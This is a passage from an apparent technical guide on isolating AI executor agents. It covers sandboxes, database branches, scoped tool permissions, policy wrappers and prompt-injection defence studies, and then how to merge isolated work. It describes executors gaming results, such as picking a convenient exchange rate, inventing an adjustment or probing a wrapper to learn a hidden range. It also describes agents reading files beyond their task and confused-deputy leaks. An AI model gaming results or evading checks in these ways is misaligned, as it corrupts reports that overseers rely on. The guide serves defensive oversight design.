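Copy-on-write works only on storage that the planner controls. The exchange-rate service, a bank's website and a hosted accounting application run on other companies' machines, and the planner can only send them requests. Some effects, such as an email that someone has already read, can't be copied or undone.

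Planarian handles some services by recording how to undo each change. For a database, it saves the old values of the affected rows, makes the change and notes which rows are new, all in one transaction. To undo the changes, it works through them in reverse order, restoring the old values and deleting the new rows. It refuses any request that it can't undo. On 50 database tasks, recording the undo steps and taking local snapshots together added 3% to the completion time.

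Undoing changes helps when executors run one after another and nobody else uses the same data. It doesn't give parallel executors separate copies, and Planarian blocks a copied environment from using a service that can only undo. Another executor might also read a row before Planarian removes it. The saved old values are also a trace for any executor that can read them.

For parallel executors, the planner can use a service that supports separate branches, create a test account in each service, or replace the service with a file. The currency executor only needs a table of official exchange rates, which the planner can save beforehand.

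### Databases and browsers

A database branch is a writable copy that shares unchanged data with its parent. The currency executor can't see what other executors later write to their own branches, unless its login also gives it access to those branches. But a branch starts with everything in the parent, including any `expected_total` column. A filtered copy contains only the rows and columns that the planner selects, which for the currency executor could be one table with one row. Summary tables and saved reports need particular care, since they may repeat figures that the planner has removed elsewhere. If several executors need a large part of the same data, the planner can make one filtered copy and give each executor its own branch of that copy.

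*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compared several databases that support branches and found a trade-off between two of the most capable, Neon and Dolt. Neon gives each active branch its own computing resources, so queries stay fast. But creating a branch took about 25 times as long in Neon as in Dolt, and switching between branches took up to 1,500 times as long, partly because the researchers ran Neon as a hosted service and Dolt on their own machine. A branch in Dolt is just a new pointer, much as in git, but all branches share one server. As branches and changes accumulated, some of Dolt's reads became thousands of times slower than Neon's.

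Creating very large numbers of branches can add little overhead. In *Git4Data* (2026), 1,000 agents each branched a database at once, and the overhead of branching was negligible compared with the processing and disk access that the agents then needed. But deleting a branch doesn't always delete its data. Dolt kept the full history of branches that Ang and colleagues had deleted, so the planner shouldn't give an executor access to that history.

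Even without database branching, PostgreSQL can copy a whole database from a template, but only while nothing else is connected to the template. The planner should therefore prepare a filtered template that no running program uses.

For browser work, the equivalent is a fresh profile. The browser may still save downloads to a folder outside the profile, so each executor needs its own download folder. Signing in to the browser itself can bring in bookmarks and history from another machine, so the planner should turn this off.

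A separate test account keeps other executors' drafts and searches out of view. It works best in a test version of the application that contains only invented records or those the subtask needs. The planner has to reset the account after each run or create a new one. If the site emails login codes, each account also needs its own mailbox, or an executor looking for its code may read messages meant for the others.

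The table gives the main costs of each option.

| Option | Start-up | Storage and memory | Money and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | None | None | Revising the wording when files change |
| Worktree | Writing out the files | Another set of files, with shared history | Merging the results and removing old worktrees |
| Export of chosen files | Copying those files | Those files only | Keeping the list of files current |
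| Container without a network | About a second, once the image exists | One shared image, plus each executor's changes | Updating the image and supplying outside data as files |
| MicroVM | Slower than a container | More memory than a container | Larger machines or smaller batches |
| Snapshot restored for each subtask | Depends mainly on how much memory it includes | One base, plus changes | Taking a new snapshot when software or inputs change |
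| Filtered database copy | Grows with the number of rows | The selected rows | Revising the filter when tables change |
| Database branch | Fast in Dolt, slower in Neon | Mostly the changes | Computing resources for each active branch in Neon |
| Fresh browser profile and test account | Starting the browser and logging in | A small folder | Possible extra licences and resetting test data |

### Building the currency executor's environment

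A script can carry out most of these steps, so that each run starts in the same way.

1. Start with an empty environment. The planner takes a container image with Python and ordinary command-line tools but no company files, and starts it without a network. It passes on only the environment variables that the executor needs, which for this subtask may be none.

2. Add the inputs that the visibility table allows. These are the EUR 200,000, the date, the approved source for the rate and the rounding rule. The planner saves the official rates as `rates.csv`. The file should cover many dates and currencies, so that finding the right rate remains part of the executor's job. The executor gets read-only access to all these files.

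3. Replace revealing names. The folder becomes `/work`, both on the host and in the container, and the field `q3_euro_revenue` becomes `amount_eur`. The planner keeps a list of the original names outside the environment so that it can put the result back in the right place. It shouldn't disguise anything that the executor needs to understand, such as the currency or the date.

4. Write local tests with invented inputs. Besides a simple conversion of EUR 100, a test can use a date missing from the table and check that the program reports an error instead of choosing a nearby rate. The planner must not derive a test from the final total. A test that accepts only results between $230,000 and $234,000 would reveal almost as much as the total and the $480,000 together.

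5. Run the executor in a new conversation with a time limit. If the finished report later fails and the planner wants to repeat the conversion, it should use a new environment and the same brief. A remark that the total was too low would give the executor a direction in which to adjust its figure.

6. Collect only the declared output. The script copies `result.json`, checks that it contains a dollar amount, a rate and the date of that rate, and rejects any other field. Reviewers may want the executor's program and logs as well, but the script should store these where no other executor can read them.

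7. Destroy the environment. This includes the container, its private layer and any storage volumes, test accounts or database branches that the planner created for it. Cleaning and reusing a container is faster, but the cleaning may miss something. DeepSeek does reuse containers for short, independent function calls, and Huang and colleagues describe the cleaning between them only as "best-effort".

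The currency executor's environment now contains neither the $712,000 nor the $480,000, but it still has everything the executor needs to arrive at $220,000.

### One container or twenty

Suppose a larger report has 20 subtasks, and the planner can run all the executors in one container or give each its own. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) gave models a general-purpose container for many kinds of task. Its small setup used one image of about 1.1 GB for all tasks, and a container took about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at its peak.

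The example also assumes that:

- each executor runs for ten minutes and writes 100 MB of files;
- the work itself takes up the 150 MB difference between idle and peak memory;
- each container takes 0.82 seconds to create, start and remove, as in *VLM-in-Sandbox*;
- a machine with 8 GB of memory costs $0.20 an hour, which is an invented price.

| | One shared container | 20 separate containers |
|---|---|---|
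| Creating, starting and removing | 0.82 seconds | 16.4 seconds, one after another |
| Peak memory | 50 + 20 × 150 = 3,050 MB | 20 × 200 = 4,000 MB |
| Disk space with a shared image | 1.1 + 2.0 = 3.1 GB | 1.1 + 2.0 = 3.1 GB |
| Disk space without a shared image | 3.1 GB | 22 + 2.0 = 24 GB |
| Machine cost for the run | About 3.3 cents | About 3.4 cents |

Under these assumptions, separate containers cost about a tenth of a cent more per run. They become more expensive if each executor has to install its own software. If each installation took one minute, that would add 19 minutes of processing in total, and the containers would also need network access. Installing the software in the shared image beforehand avoids both problems.

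If each microVM needed 512 MB, 20 of them would take up about 10 GB and would not fit on the machine. The planner could run them in two batches of ten, which would take ten minutes longer and cost another 3.3 cents. If each executor also needed a database branch, the 20 branches would reach the limit on active branches that Ang and colleagues encountered in Neon's hosted service, leaving none for a retry.

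Most of the expense is likely to be people's time. If someone spends ten minutes on each subtask deciding what the executor may see and checking the exported files, the 20 subtasks take 200 minutes, or $200 at $60 an hour. Much of this work carries over to the next run if the company produces the report every quarter, but for a one-time task the expense may be a reason to separate only the few subtasks whose results an executor could most easily distort.

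## Limiting each subtask's tools and permissions

A tool that runs outside the currency executor's container can fetch the $712,000 and the $480,000 even if the container holds neither figure. Agent programs often send tool calls to a server outside the container, which runs them under its own login. If the planner gives the executor the company's document search, a query for "Q3 revenue" may return the expected total even though the container has no network access. A shared password also gives the executor too much access if it opens every table in a database when the executor needs only one row.

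*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* describes a 2026 test of NemoClaw, an agent that runs entirely inside a sandbox. The researchers installed two add-ons, had the first save a secret to a file, and had the second try to read it. The second add-on succeeded because the sandbox restricted what the agent could do to the host machine but didn't keep one add-on's files from the other.

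### Tools, actions, resources and time

A scoped permission lets an executor use a tool or resource only as much as its subtask requires. To define one, the planner chooses which tools the executor may call, what it may do with them, which resources it may use them on, and how long the permission lasts.

The currency executor needs to look up rates, so it gets a rate tool and no document search. Reading is the dangerous action when the planner wants to withhold a target from an executor, although security rules usually focus on writing, sending and paying because these do the visible damage. Permission to read one named document is much safer than permission to read a folder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says a designer should also limit how much of a tool's output returns to the model. Otherwise, a permitted document might arrive with its folder name and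 links to related reports.

A permission that is harmless when granted can later become a leak. Suppose the currency executor may read a folder that contains only the rounding rule. If the classification executor later saves its $480,000 figure there, the currency executor can read that too. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore treats authorising each call and keeping access minimal over time as different properties. The planner can avoid the problem by granting access to named files instead of folders and ending all of an executor's permissions when it delivers its result.

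Outside services often don't offer a right as narrow as the subtask. MiniScope, a permission system from 2025, works with OAuth scopes, the named rights that people grant when they connect an app to an online account. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope ranks scopes by which ones contain others, then settles the remaining choices with an integer program over a cost model. In general, such a program sets xₛ to 1 if it grants scope s and to 0 if not, and with cₛ for the cost of the scope, it looks for the choice that will

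minimise Σ cₛxₛ while covering every call the subtask needs.

Which scope to grant depends on how scopes are compared. Suppose the accounting service offers "all accounts, this quarter" and "euro accounts, all years". Either covers the EUR 200,000, and neither contains the other. Choosing the scope with fewer records might favor the first, but the executor could then total the dollar accounts itself. For a split task, the comparison should reflect what each scope reveals about the withheld facts.

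### A policy for the currency executor

Assume that the exchange rates come from a live service and the rounding rule from the company's document store. The executor can run any command inside its container, so the policy only has to cover the tools that run outside:

```
for executor a7f3, until it submits a result or 15 minutes pass:

  allow get_rate
    if the source is "official" and the currencies are EUR and USD
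    at most 10 calls

  allow read_document
    if the document is "rounding-rule"
    return the text only

  allow submit_result
    if the fields are amount_usd, rate and rate_date
    and get_rate returned that rate for that date

  refuse everything else
```

The policy does not restrict the date, because a rule that permitted only the quarter-end date would hide any mistake the executor made in choosing the date. The last condition on `submit_result` blocks the false rate of 1.16 unless 1.16 was the official rate on the date the executor gives.

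A wrapper, a program between the model and its tools, applies the policy. When the executor requests the official EUR to USD rate for 30 September, the wrapper identifies the caller from its connection, since a model could write any name into the call. It checks the time limit, the number of earlier calls and each argument. Then it contacts the rate service with a key that the executor never sees, and returns 1.10. It leaves out the number of requests remaining that day because executors could use it to signal each other.

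The executor then calls `read_document("q3-revenue-report")` to find out what its figure is for. The wrapper finds a rule for this tool, but the document doesn't match it, so the wrapper returns "Not available for this task" without contacting the document store. It also records the attempt in a log that no executor can read.

Checking only how a path begins can allow access outside the permitted directory. For example, `/work/../jobs/expected_total.json` begins with `/work` but refers to a file in `/jobs`. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a permission system for coding agents that resolves such paths before checking them. CapScope also splits compound shell commands and checks each part, so permission to run the tests doesn't extend to a second command on the same line.

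### Where to enforce the policy

The planner can put a rule in four places, and they differ in what they guarantee.

| Place | What it guarantees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing, since the model may ignore it | Any call the model decides to make |
| Tool wrapper | It checks the tool and arguments of every call that goes through it | Tools that bypass it, and what a permitted program does once it runs |
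| Operating system | It limits files and connections for every program the executor starts | Which record a program requests over a permitted connection |
| Remote service | It refuses forbidden records however the request arrives | Differences between executors that share a login |

Many developers may mistake a list of tools for a wrapper of this kind. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that, by default, they control which tools an agent gets but don't check whether it may make a particular call. An executor with `read_document` could then read any document that the tool can open.

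A shell weakens the wrapper because a single tool can then do almost anything. CapScope lets agents run `grep`, `find` and `ls`, which can inspect files outside the paths an agent is allowed to read. A permitted test command also runs whatever code the project contains. Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope doesn't provide confidentiality and that designers who need it must add a sandbox. For the currency executor, the container therefore limits the shell and the wrapper limits the remote tools. If the document store supports separate logins, giving the executor one that opens only the rounding rule would protect the report even if the wrapper had a bug.

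### What current agents lack

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* compared four open-source assistants that run on a user's machine and can install add-ons. All four controlled file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text. In an operating system, by contrast, the kernel enforces such limits from outside the program it restricts. Fine-grained permissions were also uncommon. IronClaw, the assistant designed for security, had only four broad permissions for its sandboxed tools.

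The researchers tried 16 attacks, up to three times each, mostly with recommended settings. OpenClaw was vulnerable to all 16, NemoClaw to 11, and IronClaw and Nanobot to seven each, although four attacks did not apply to IronClaw. The attack in which one add-on reads another's file succeeded on all three assistants it applied to.

A more cautious model prevented some attacks. When the researchers replaced the open model Qwen3.5 with GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, without adapting the attacks, only five succeeded. One of the five was reading the other add-on's file, which probably succeeded because it looks like ordinary work. An executor reading files it doesn't need would look just as ordinary, so a planner shouldn't count on the model to refuse. The comparison did not include coding agents such as Claude Code, which restrict tools and privileges more tightly.

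### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that uses its own wide access on behalf of a caller with little access. Suppose the company runs a finance assistant that can read every report, and the currency executor is allowed to ask it about euro amounts. The executor can't open the revenue report, but it can ask the assistant which total its figure has to fit, and the assistant may answer $712,000. The executor has permission to call the assistant, and the assistant has permission to read the report, but nobody has checked whether the executor is allowed to have that total.

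To prevent this, the assistant should pass on the caller's identity, and the document store should permit only what both may do:

rights used = rights of the caller ∩ rights of the tool.

The assistant could then open only the rounding rule for this caller. Telling it to keep reports confidential would be weaker, since it could still read them.

The planner can also become a confused deputy, because it has access to the target and its answers to an executor's questions may hint at it. A separate model that has only the brief could answer routine questions, and the planner would answer only when the brief is incomplete.

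An executor that can start its own subagents might also get around its limits by requesting a subagent with more tools. In CapScope, a model can request any permissions for a subagent, but the program grants only those within the limit set for the delegating agent. An executor with access to the folder `src` can give a subagent access to one file in it, but an executor with access to only that file can't give a subagent the whole folder. The top-level agent's limit covers the whole task, so the agent can let a subagent edit files even when it can only read them itself.

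Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, sort failures by which of five boundaries breaks first: between user and agent, agent and tools, agent and execution, one agent and another, or the system and its environment. Suppose the finance assistant reveals the $712,000, and the currency executor mentions it in a note to the adding executor, which then invents a $12,000 adjustment. A reviewer will notice the adjustment first, but the planner needs to fix the finance tool, where the failure began. Jing and colleagues also point out that a series of harmless-looking calls can be unsafe as a whole. For example, a wrapper that checks each call separately would miss the subtraction of one permitted total from another.

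### Tests against injected instructions

Researchers have tested most of these systems against prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a file, email or web page as if it were an order from its user. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024; later published at the security conference NDSS 2025) runs each app in a separate process with its own model and memory. A central hub passes messages between the apps in fixed formats and asks the user for permission.

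Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks using GPT-4. In a comparable system without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission request, always with a warning, and could succeed only if the user agreed. Both systems did equally well on ordinary tasks with apps. Isolation added less than 30% to the time for about three quarters of queries, but tasks with several apps took 65 seconds on average instead of 30. On a sample of queries, IsolateGPT cost about 1.85 times as much. The hub also passes the user's query to the main app, so the design keeps apps away from each other's data but doesn't hide the overall task.

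Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, used rules on tools and arguments much like the currency executor's policy. A language model writes the first version from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, then compares the calls allowed by the old policy P and the new policy P′. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

where A is the set of allowed calls, the change only removes permissions and takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval.

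With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark. It had little effect on ordinary work. These results are for a user who approves every request. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo.

Progent can give each agent its own policy, but Shi and colleagues used a single policy for the coordinator and all six specialists in their multi-agent test, because the agents served the same user. For the revenue report, a shared policy would have to let the adding executor read the $480,000 figure, and the currency executor could then read it too.

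CapScope gives each subagent separate permissions. Before any agent reads the project, a model uses the user's request and the file names to predict which permissions the whole task will need. CapScope sets these as a fixed upper limit and gives each subagent only some of them. Bouras and colleagues tested it in 300 runs on five Python repair tasks. The injected action took place in 3 of 75 runs under CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the alternatives, which included a single policy for all agents. Agents completed 68 repairs under CapScope and 68 to 72 under the alternatives. This is the most relevant result for split tasks, though it covers only five tasks.

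These results only partly apply to an executor that is curious or under pressure to score well. A wrapper still blocks a forbidden call whatever prompted it, but the success rates don't carry over, because the attacks mostly aimed at harmful actions and an executor can learn the target just by reading. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task. This is sensible against theft, but those tools might include the one that opens the revenue report. An executor can also misuse permissions it needs. For example, it might request rates for ten dates and choose the rate closest to 1.16, and the policy would allow every call.

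Wu and colleagues also tested a case without an attacker. A user told a health app about recent heart surgery and later asked a travel app to book a flight. Without isolation, the system included the surgery in the booking. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first, and after the user declined, the travel app had to ask for the missing details.

### Refusals that don't reveal the task

A refusal message can reveal more to an executor than which call was blocked. Progent's default message explains why the call isn't allowed, then repeats the user's task and asks the agent to continue with it. This reminder helps a single agent that an injected instruction has distracted. If the planner used the same message in the revenue system, the currency executor could learn the whole assignment by making one forbidden call.

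As with database errors, the reply should be the same whether a document is forbidden or doesn't exist.

| Situation | Revealing reply | Neutral reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reading another executor's result | "Only the adding executor may read the dollar revenue" | "Not available for this task" |
| Guessing the name of a real document | "Access to q3-revenue-report denied" | "Not available for this task" |
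| Requesting a rate from a bank | "Finance will check the total against official rates" | "Use source: official" |
| Writing a date in the wrong format | None needed | "Write the date as YYYY-MM-DD" |

The last two replies can be specific because they concern only the executor's own subtask. An executor that misspells "rounding-rule" gets the vaguer reply and can't tell that the name was wrong, so its brief should list the exact names of its inputs.

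Forbidden tools should not appear in the executor's tool list, since their names and descriptions may reveal the task. IsolateGPT instead shows every app the same list of functions that the system supports, so an app can't infer the current task from the list. It also hides which other apps the user has installed and gives apps temporary identifiers. However, Wu and colleagues found that the long list slowed planning, and suggested showing each app only the functions it is likely to need. For executors with narrow subtasks, the short list is usually better, provided that the tool names are neutral.

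The planner should also keep the policy itself out of the executor's view, because any list of forbidden files is itself a trace.

### The cost of writing and approving rules

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring attacks prevented, wrongly refused calls, the burden on users and added delay. A report with 20 subtasks first needs 20 written policies, and a change to a tool's arguments may require updating all of them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says that writing such policies by hand is error-prone and that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules.

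Rules that are too narrow block legitimate work. If 30 September is a bank holiday, the executor may need the previous day's rate, which a policy limited to one date would block. Coarse rules can be worse. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a filter that removes whole tools before the agent starts. The filter either blocked a tool the task needed or allowed it with any arguments, so it was less useful and less secure than Progent.

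Approval requests let a person correct a narrow policy, but people may stop reading them. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, only 6% of policy updates needed approval, but at that rate a reviewer would still get about 18 requests per report if 20 executors each made 15 updates. These requests are harder to judge than a request to email an unknown address, because the reviewer has to work out what a document would reveal to this executor. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* warns that users tend to grant too much access when they tire of such requests. Wu and colleagues granted every request automatically, so their timings don't include the time a person would spend reviewing them. For short subtasks, I would refuse all extra permissions, correct the policy afterwards and rerun the subtask in a new environment.

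Using a model to write the policies saves time, but that model may need to see the overall task. Progent's and CapScope's policy models both read the user's whole request. The policy model should therefore run separately from the executors. Even then, it might include information about the task in a rule. For example, if a rule limited the result to a narrow range, the currency executor could find that range by submitting different amounts until the wrapper accepted one.

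It would be safer for one model to write the policy from the brief alone, and for the planner, which knows the whole task, to then remove any permission that would expose a withheld fact. A solver like Progent's could confirm that the planner only removed permissions. If the executor can't work without a permission the planner removed, the subtask depends on something the planner wanted to withhold, and the planner should divide the work differently.

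## Combining work done in isolation

The planner has to combine results from executors that never saw each other's work into one report. Suppose the classification executor gives its total in thousands of dollars, as `480`, while the currency executor gives its total in dollars, as `220000`. Both figures are correct, but an executor that adds them without knowing their units will report revenue of $220,480. If the first two executors had shared a directory, one would probably have noticed the other's unit and used it.

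Isolation often does the most harm when the planner combines the results. In the earlier example with 20 subtasks, separate containers added only about a tenth of a cent to the bill, but a mismatch between two finished steps can spoil both, and it may stay hidden until the planner puts them together. Executors that write code have even more to agree on, including function names, the data those functions return and who edits which lines.

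### Pairs of requests built to interact

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao et al., 2026) measured this loss with ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 pairs of programming requests. Both requests in a pair concern the same open-source project. One comes from SWE-Bench Pro, and the other is something a different developer might have asked for. The researchers wrote this second request for 27 pairs, and GPT 5.6 Sol wrote it for the other 128.

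In the 85 contradictory pairs, both requests change the same code. For example, a function in the Ansible project checks whether a string is a valid variable name. One request is to make it reject reserved words such as `None` and non-ASCII letters. The other is to add an option to accept names with dots, such as `foo.bar`. One function can do both, but solutions written separately change the same lines. The researchers kept a contradictory pair only if a mechanical merge of the two reference solutions failed the tests.

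In the 70 complementary pairs, the edits can merge cleanly, but the two parts have to use the same interface. In one pair, the first request identifies the model of a network switch, and the second uses that model to choose the right software identifiers. Neither solution passes the joint test on its own.

The researchers varied when the agents worked, what they could see and whether they could exchange messages. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the pairs, 50 contradictory and 35 complementary. In the table, success means the combined code passed the joint tests. Token counts are weighted roughly by price and shown relative to a single agent given both requests.

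| Setting | What an agent knows of the other's work | Contradictory: success | Tokens | Complementary: success | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | Everything | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Orchestrator with two subagents | Whatever the orchestrator passes on | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| One hand-off | The second agent sees the first one's files | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
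| Two turns each | The files as the last turn left them | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
| Parallel, unaware | Nothing | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, aware | That another agent exists | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Parallel, with messages (best of four variants) | What the other agent writes | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Parallel, with messages and the other's request | The request and the messages | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

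Dividing the relative tokens by the success rate gives the compute spent for each pair solved. On contradictory pairs, this is

- 1.00 / 0.62 ≈ 1.6 for one agent with both requests,
- 1.17 / 0.16 ≈ 7.3 for two unaware agents,
- 1.18 / 0.54 ≈ 2.2 for one hand-off.

Two unaware agents used hardly more tokens per attempt than one agent did, but about four and a half times as many per success. On complementary pairs, the same calculation gives 1.2, 2.0 and 1.5.

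Better work on each part would not have closed the gap. When Mediratta and colleagues let parallel agents run the tests for their own requests, each agent's code passed its own tests in 98% of contradictory pairs, but the combined code passed in only 38%. Even that 38% is a favourable figure, because the researchers tried three ways of combining the code and counted a success if any of them worked.

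Messages were of limited help. Recipients never read about a third of them, and read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit. Even when agents with contradictory requests had agreed on specific names or a division of the work, their edits conflicted in 61% of runs. Agents did better when each also had the other's request, and in most of those conversations they made one agent responsible for the disputed code. Runs in which they did this succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest.

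The pattern holds for open-weight models as well as Opus. The researchers ran six combinations of these models and agent programs on all 155 pairs. On contradictory pairs, average success was 60% for one agent, 19% for two unaware agents and 60% for one hand-off. On complementary pairs, it was 72%, 53% and 71%.

### How much of this applies to a planner

The researchers selected the pairs because they interact, so the fall from 62% to 16% doesn't predict what a planner would lose on an ordinary task. A planner can also avoid many of these conflicts by giving all changes to one function to the same executor. Most of the settings represent two developers who don't know about each other, but a planner knows about every subtask.

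The orchestrator setting is closer to the systems discussed here. One agent received both requests and had to delegate each to a subagent, without editing anything itself. With Opus, its success rates of 58% and 77% were not significantly below those of a single agent, though the samples are small. The open-weight combinations lost more and averaged 46% and 59%. But the orchestrator could tell its subagents anything and run them one after the other, so the setting measures the loss in success from delegating, not from withholding information. On pairs like these, a planner that doesn't tell each subagent about the other request would probably do worse than the orchestrator but, if it writes good briefs, better than two unaware agents.

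*CooperBench* (2026) found a similar loss among agents that knew they were teammates and had instructions to communicate. Two cooperating agents did much worse than one agent with the same total workload, which the paper calls a "curse of coordination". *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that those agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating without raising their overall success. CooperBench describes many of the messages as vague or inaccurate, while Mediratta and colleagues found that most messages in their benchmark addressed the right topic but arrived too late or didn't change what the agents did. Unrestricted conversation between executors recovers only part of the loss and is the hardest channel to keep free of leaks.

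A planner has several other ways to make the parts fit together:

| Method | What an executor learns about other subtasks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interface contract written beforehand | The names and formats that the parts share | Foreseeing where the parts meet |
| Separate integrator | Nothing | Checking that the integrator doesn't redo the steps |
| Release of checked results | The finished results it needs | Waiting for the earlier steps and checking them |
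| Sequential hand-off | All the files that earlier executors leave | No parallel work |
| Managed shared workspace | Everything, including drafts | Isolation itself |

### Contracts written beforehand

An interface contract specifies what each part receives and returns. The contract for the currency conversion could be:

```
convert(amount_eur, date) returns
  amount_usd   in dollars, with two decimals
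  rate         in dollars per euro
  rate_date    as YYYY-MM-DD
  or an error if there is no rate for that date
```

A matching contract for the classification step would have prevented the $220,480 total. Neither contract mentions the revenue report. The unit needs to be explicit because a data type check alone would accept both `480` and `480000`.

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested how much detail a contract needs. In 51 tasks, two Claude Sonnet 4 agents each wrote half the functions of a Python class without seeing the code that set up its shared data. The combined code passed 58% of its tests on average when the function descriptions named the data structures and gave examples, and 25% when the agents got only the functions' names and arguments. A single agent scored 89% with the detailed descriptions and 56% without them, so the extra detail helped it just as much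 and left it about 30 points ahead of the pair.

That gap would probably be smaller with a careful planner. Chacón Sartori instructed one agent to store everything in lists and the other to use dictionaries, and neither could see the setup code, which the single agent could. The experiment shows what happens when a contract leaves out a decision that both parts depend on.

AECP, the system that Xue and colleagues built, generates stubs from contracts. Stubs are placeholder functions with the agreed names and arguments but no working code. They let an executor write code that uses a function before another executor has finished it. A program then compares each finished part with its contract and rejects any mismatch it can prove. If a contract changes, executors that depend on it can't finish until they have read the new version.

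AECP's evaluation used three benchmarks that require building a whole code repository from a description. On average, AECP raised the test pass rate by 8.5% over a team with isolated worktrees and a central integrator, modelled on CAID, and by 28.2% over a team that exchanged free-form messages. AECP's agents also shared a workspace and passed each other findings about the code, so the gains don't come from contracts alone. A planner could use the stubs and the automatic check in separate environments, but shouldn't expect the same improvement.

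The names in a contract can reveal information about the rest of the task, as those in a tool list can, so the planner should give each executor only the entries it supplies or uses. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), one agent writes a specification of what a piece of code should achieve, and another works out the expected behaviour from the specification without seeing the code. Because the specification is the only channel between the agents, reviewers who haven't seen the code check the specification for details of how the code works. A planner could vet a contract in a similar way by showing it to a model that knows only the executor's brief and asking what the model can infer about the rest of the task.

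When an interface changes during the work, the planner has to tell the other agents exactly what the new version is. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) introduced NP-Bench, which includes a test where one agent replaces an invoice field `amount`, in dollars, with `amountCents`, in whole cents, while a second agent writes code that adds up invoices. The changes merge cleanly, but the second agent's code fails if it still uses `amount`. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in all 15 runs without coordination and in all 15 when it received only a warning that a teammate might be editing the file. When a planner gave it the exact new format and merged the other agent's change first, it succeeded in all 15.

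Muku built both the planner and the benchmark, and declared by hand which files and interfaces each task would touch. The warning and the plan differed in both timing and detail, so the test can't separate the effects of the two. Still, the vague warning was a poor choice for anyone who wants isolation, because it revealed that another agent was at work without helping the second agent do its job. An instruction such as "Use `amountCents`, a whole number of cents" is more useful and doesn't mention another agent.

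### An integrator that sees all the parts

A separate integrator can combine all the results, so the executors don't need any information about each other. How well this works depends on what information the integrator has. In ParallACT, a small language model trained to resolve merge conflicts raised the unaware Opus agents' success on contradictory pairs to only 16%, from 14% with an ordinary git merge. For the open-weight combinations, success rose from 9% to 19%.

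Chacón Sartori had more success with a merging agent that received the full description of the class. Although the executors had worked from only function names and arguments, the merged code passed 89% of its tests, about the same share as a single agent's code. Also giving the merging agent a report of where the two parts clashed did not improve the result. A merging agent therefore seems to benefit more from knowing what the finished code should do than from a list of conflicts.

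However, an agent with the full description can also write the class itself, so a score of 89% doesn't measure how much of the executors' work was kept. In the revenue report, an integrator that can change figures might correct the classification or invent a $12,000 adjustment. The planner can let the integrator rename fields and convert units, but require it to return any other change for review. The integrator doesn't need the expected total for this work. A script can compare the figures before and after integration, and for code, the planner can rerun each executor's tests on the combined version.

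### Releasing results and handing over files

Some subtasks can't start until others have finished. The executor doing the addition needs the figures $480,000 and $220,000, and an executor that tests a program needs the program. The planner can check each result and pass on only what the next subtask requires.

*MechMath Agent Team* does this with mathematical proofs. One subagent reads the problem from a file and splits it into lemmas, which are smaller statements that together prove the result. The orchestrator then gives the next subagent only the statement it has to work on. This suits mathematics because a program can check a formal proof of a lemma without using the larger theorem. But the orchestrator doesn't read the files it passes on, so it could pass on a remark about the larger theorem with a lemma unless the validation step catches it. For the revenue report, the planner should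 copy `amount_usd` into a new file instead of forwarding the classification executor's whole output.

Marcus, a system that runs several coding agents in parallel, gives each agent much more of the others' work. Marcus' *Git Worktree Isolation* (2026) explains that each agent works in its own worktree, and the system merges the agent's branch into the main one after validation. Before starting another task, an agent merges the main branch into its own worktree, so it has all the finished work, including work its task doesn't depend on. This is convenient for building software, but in the revenue report it would give the currency executor the $480,000 if the classification executor finished first.

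In a sequential hand-off, which is simpler still, the second executor starts from the files the first one left and adapts to them. In ParallACT, this recovered most of the loss on contradictory pairs without using more tokens than parallel work, though the second agent had to wait. The first executor sees none of the second's work, so the planner should start with the step whose result is hardest to check. In the revenue report, that step is the classification. The currency executor would then see the $480,000, but a reviewer can easily compare the rate it used with the published one.

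The planner should hand over the files without the edit history. When Mediratta and colleagues let agents see who had changed what, the share of hand-offs in which an agent removed at least half of the lines its predecessor had just added rose from 15% to 30%. They had expected the history to help agents preserve each other's work. The researchers concluded from the transcripts that agents often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt to fulfil the request they had been given, and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and extended it. The history also made it easy to restore an earlier version with a git command.

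The first agent's request passed its tests in 37% of sequential runs with an overwrite and 73% of those without one. However, access to the history didn't significantly change Opus's overall success rate after one hand-off. On contradictory pairs, the rate was 50% with access and 54% without, and on complementary pairs it was 77% either way. Hiding the commit messages by exporting only the files therefore does little or no harm to integration, at least for requests like these.

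### Sharing the workspace under rules

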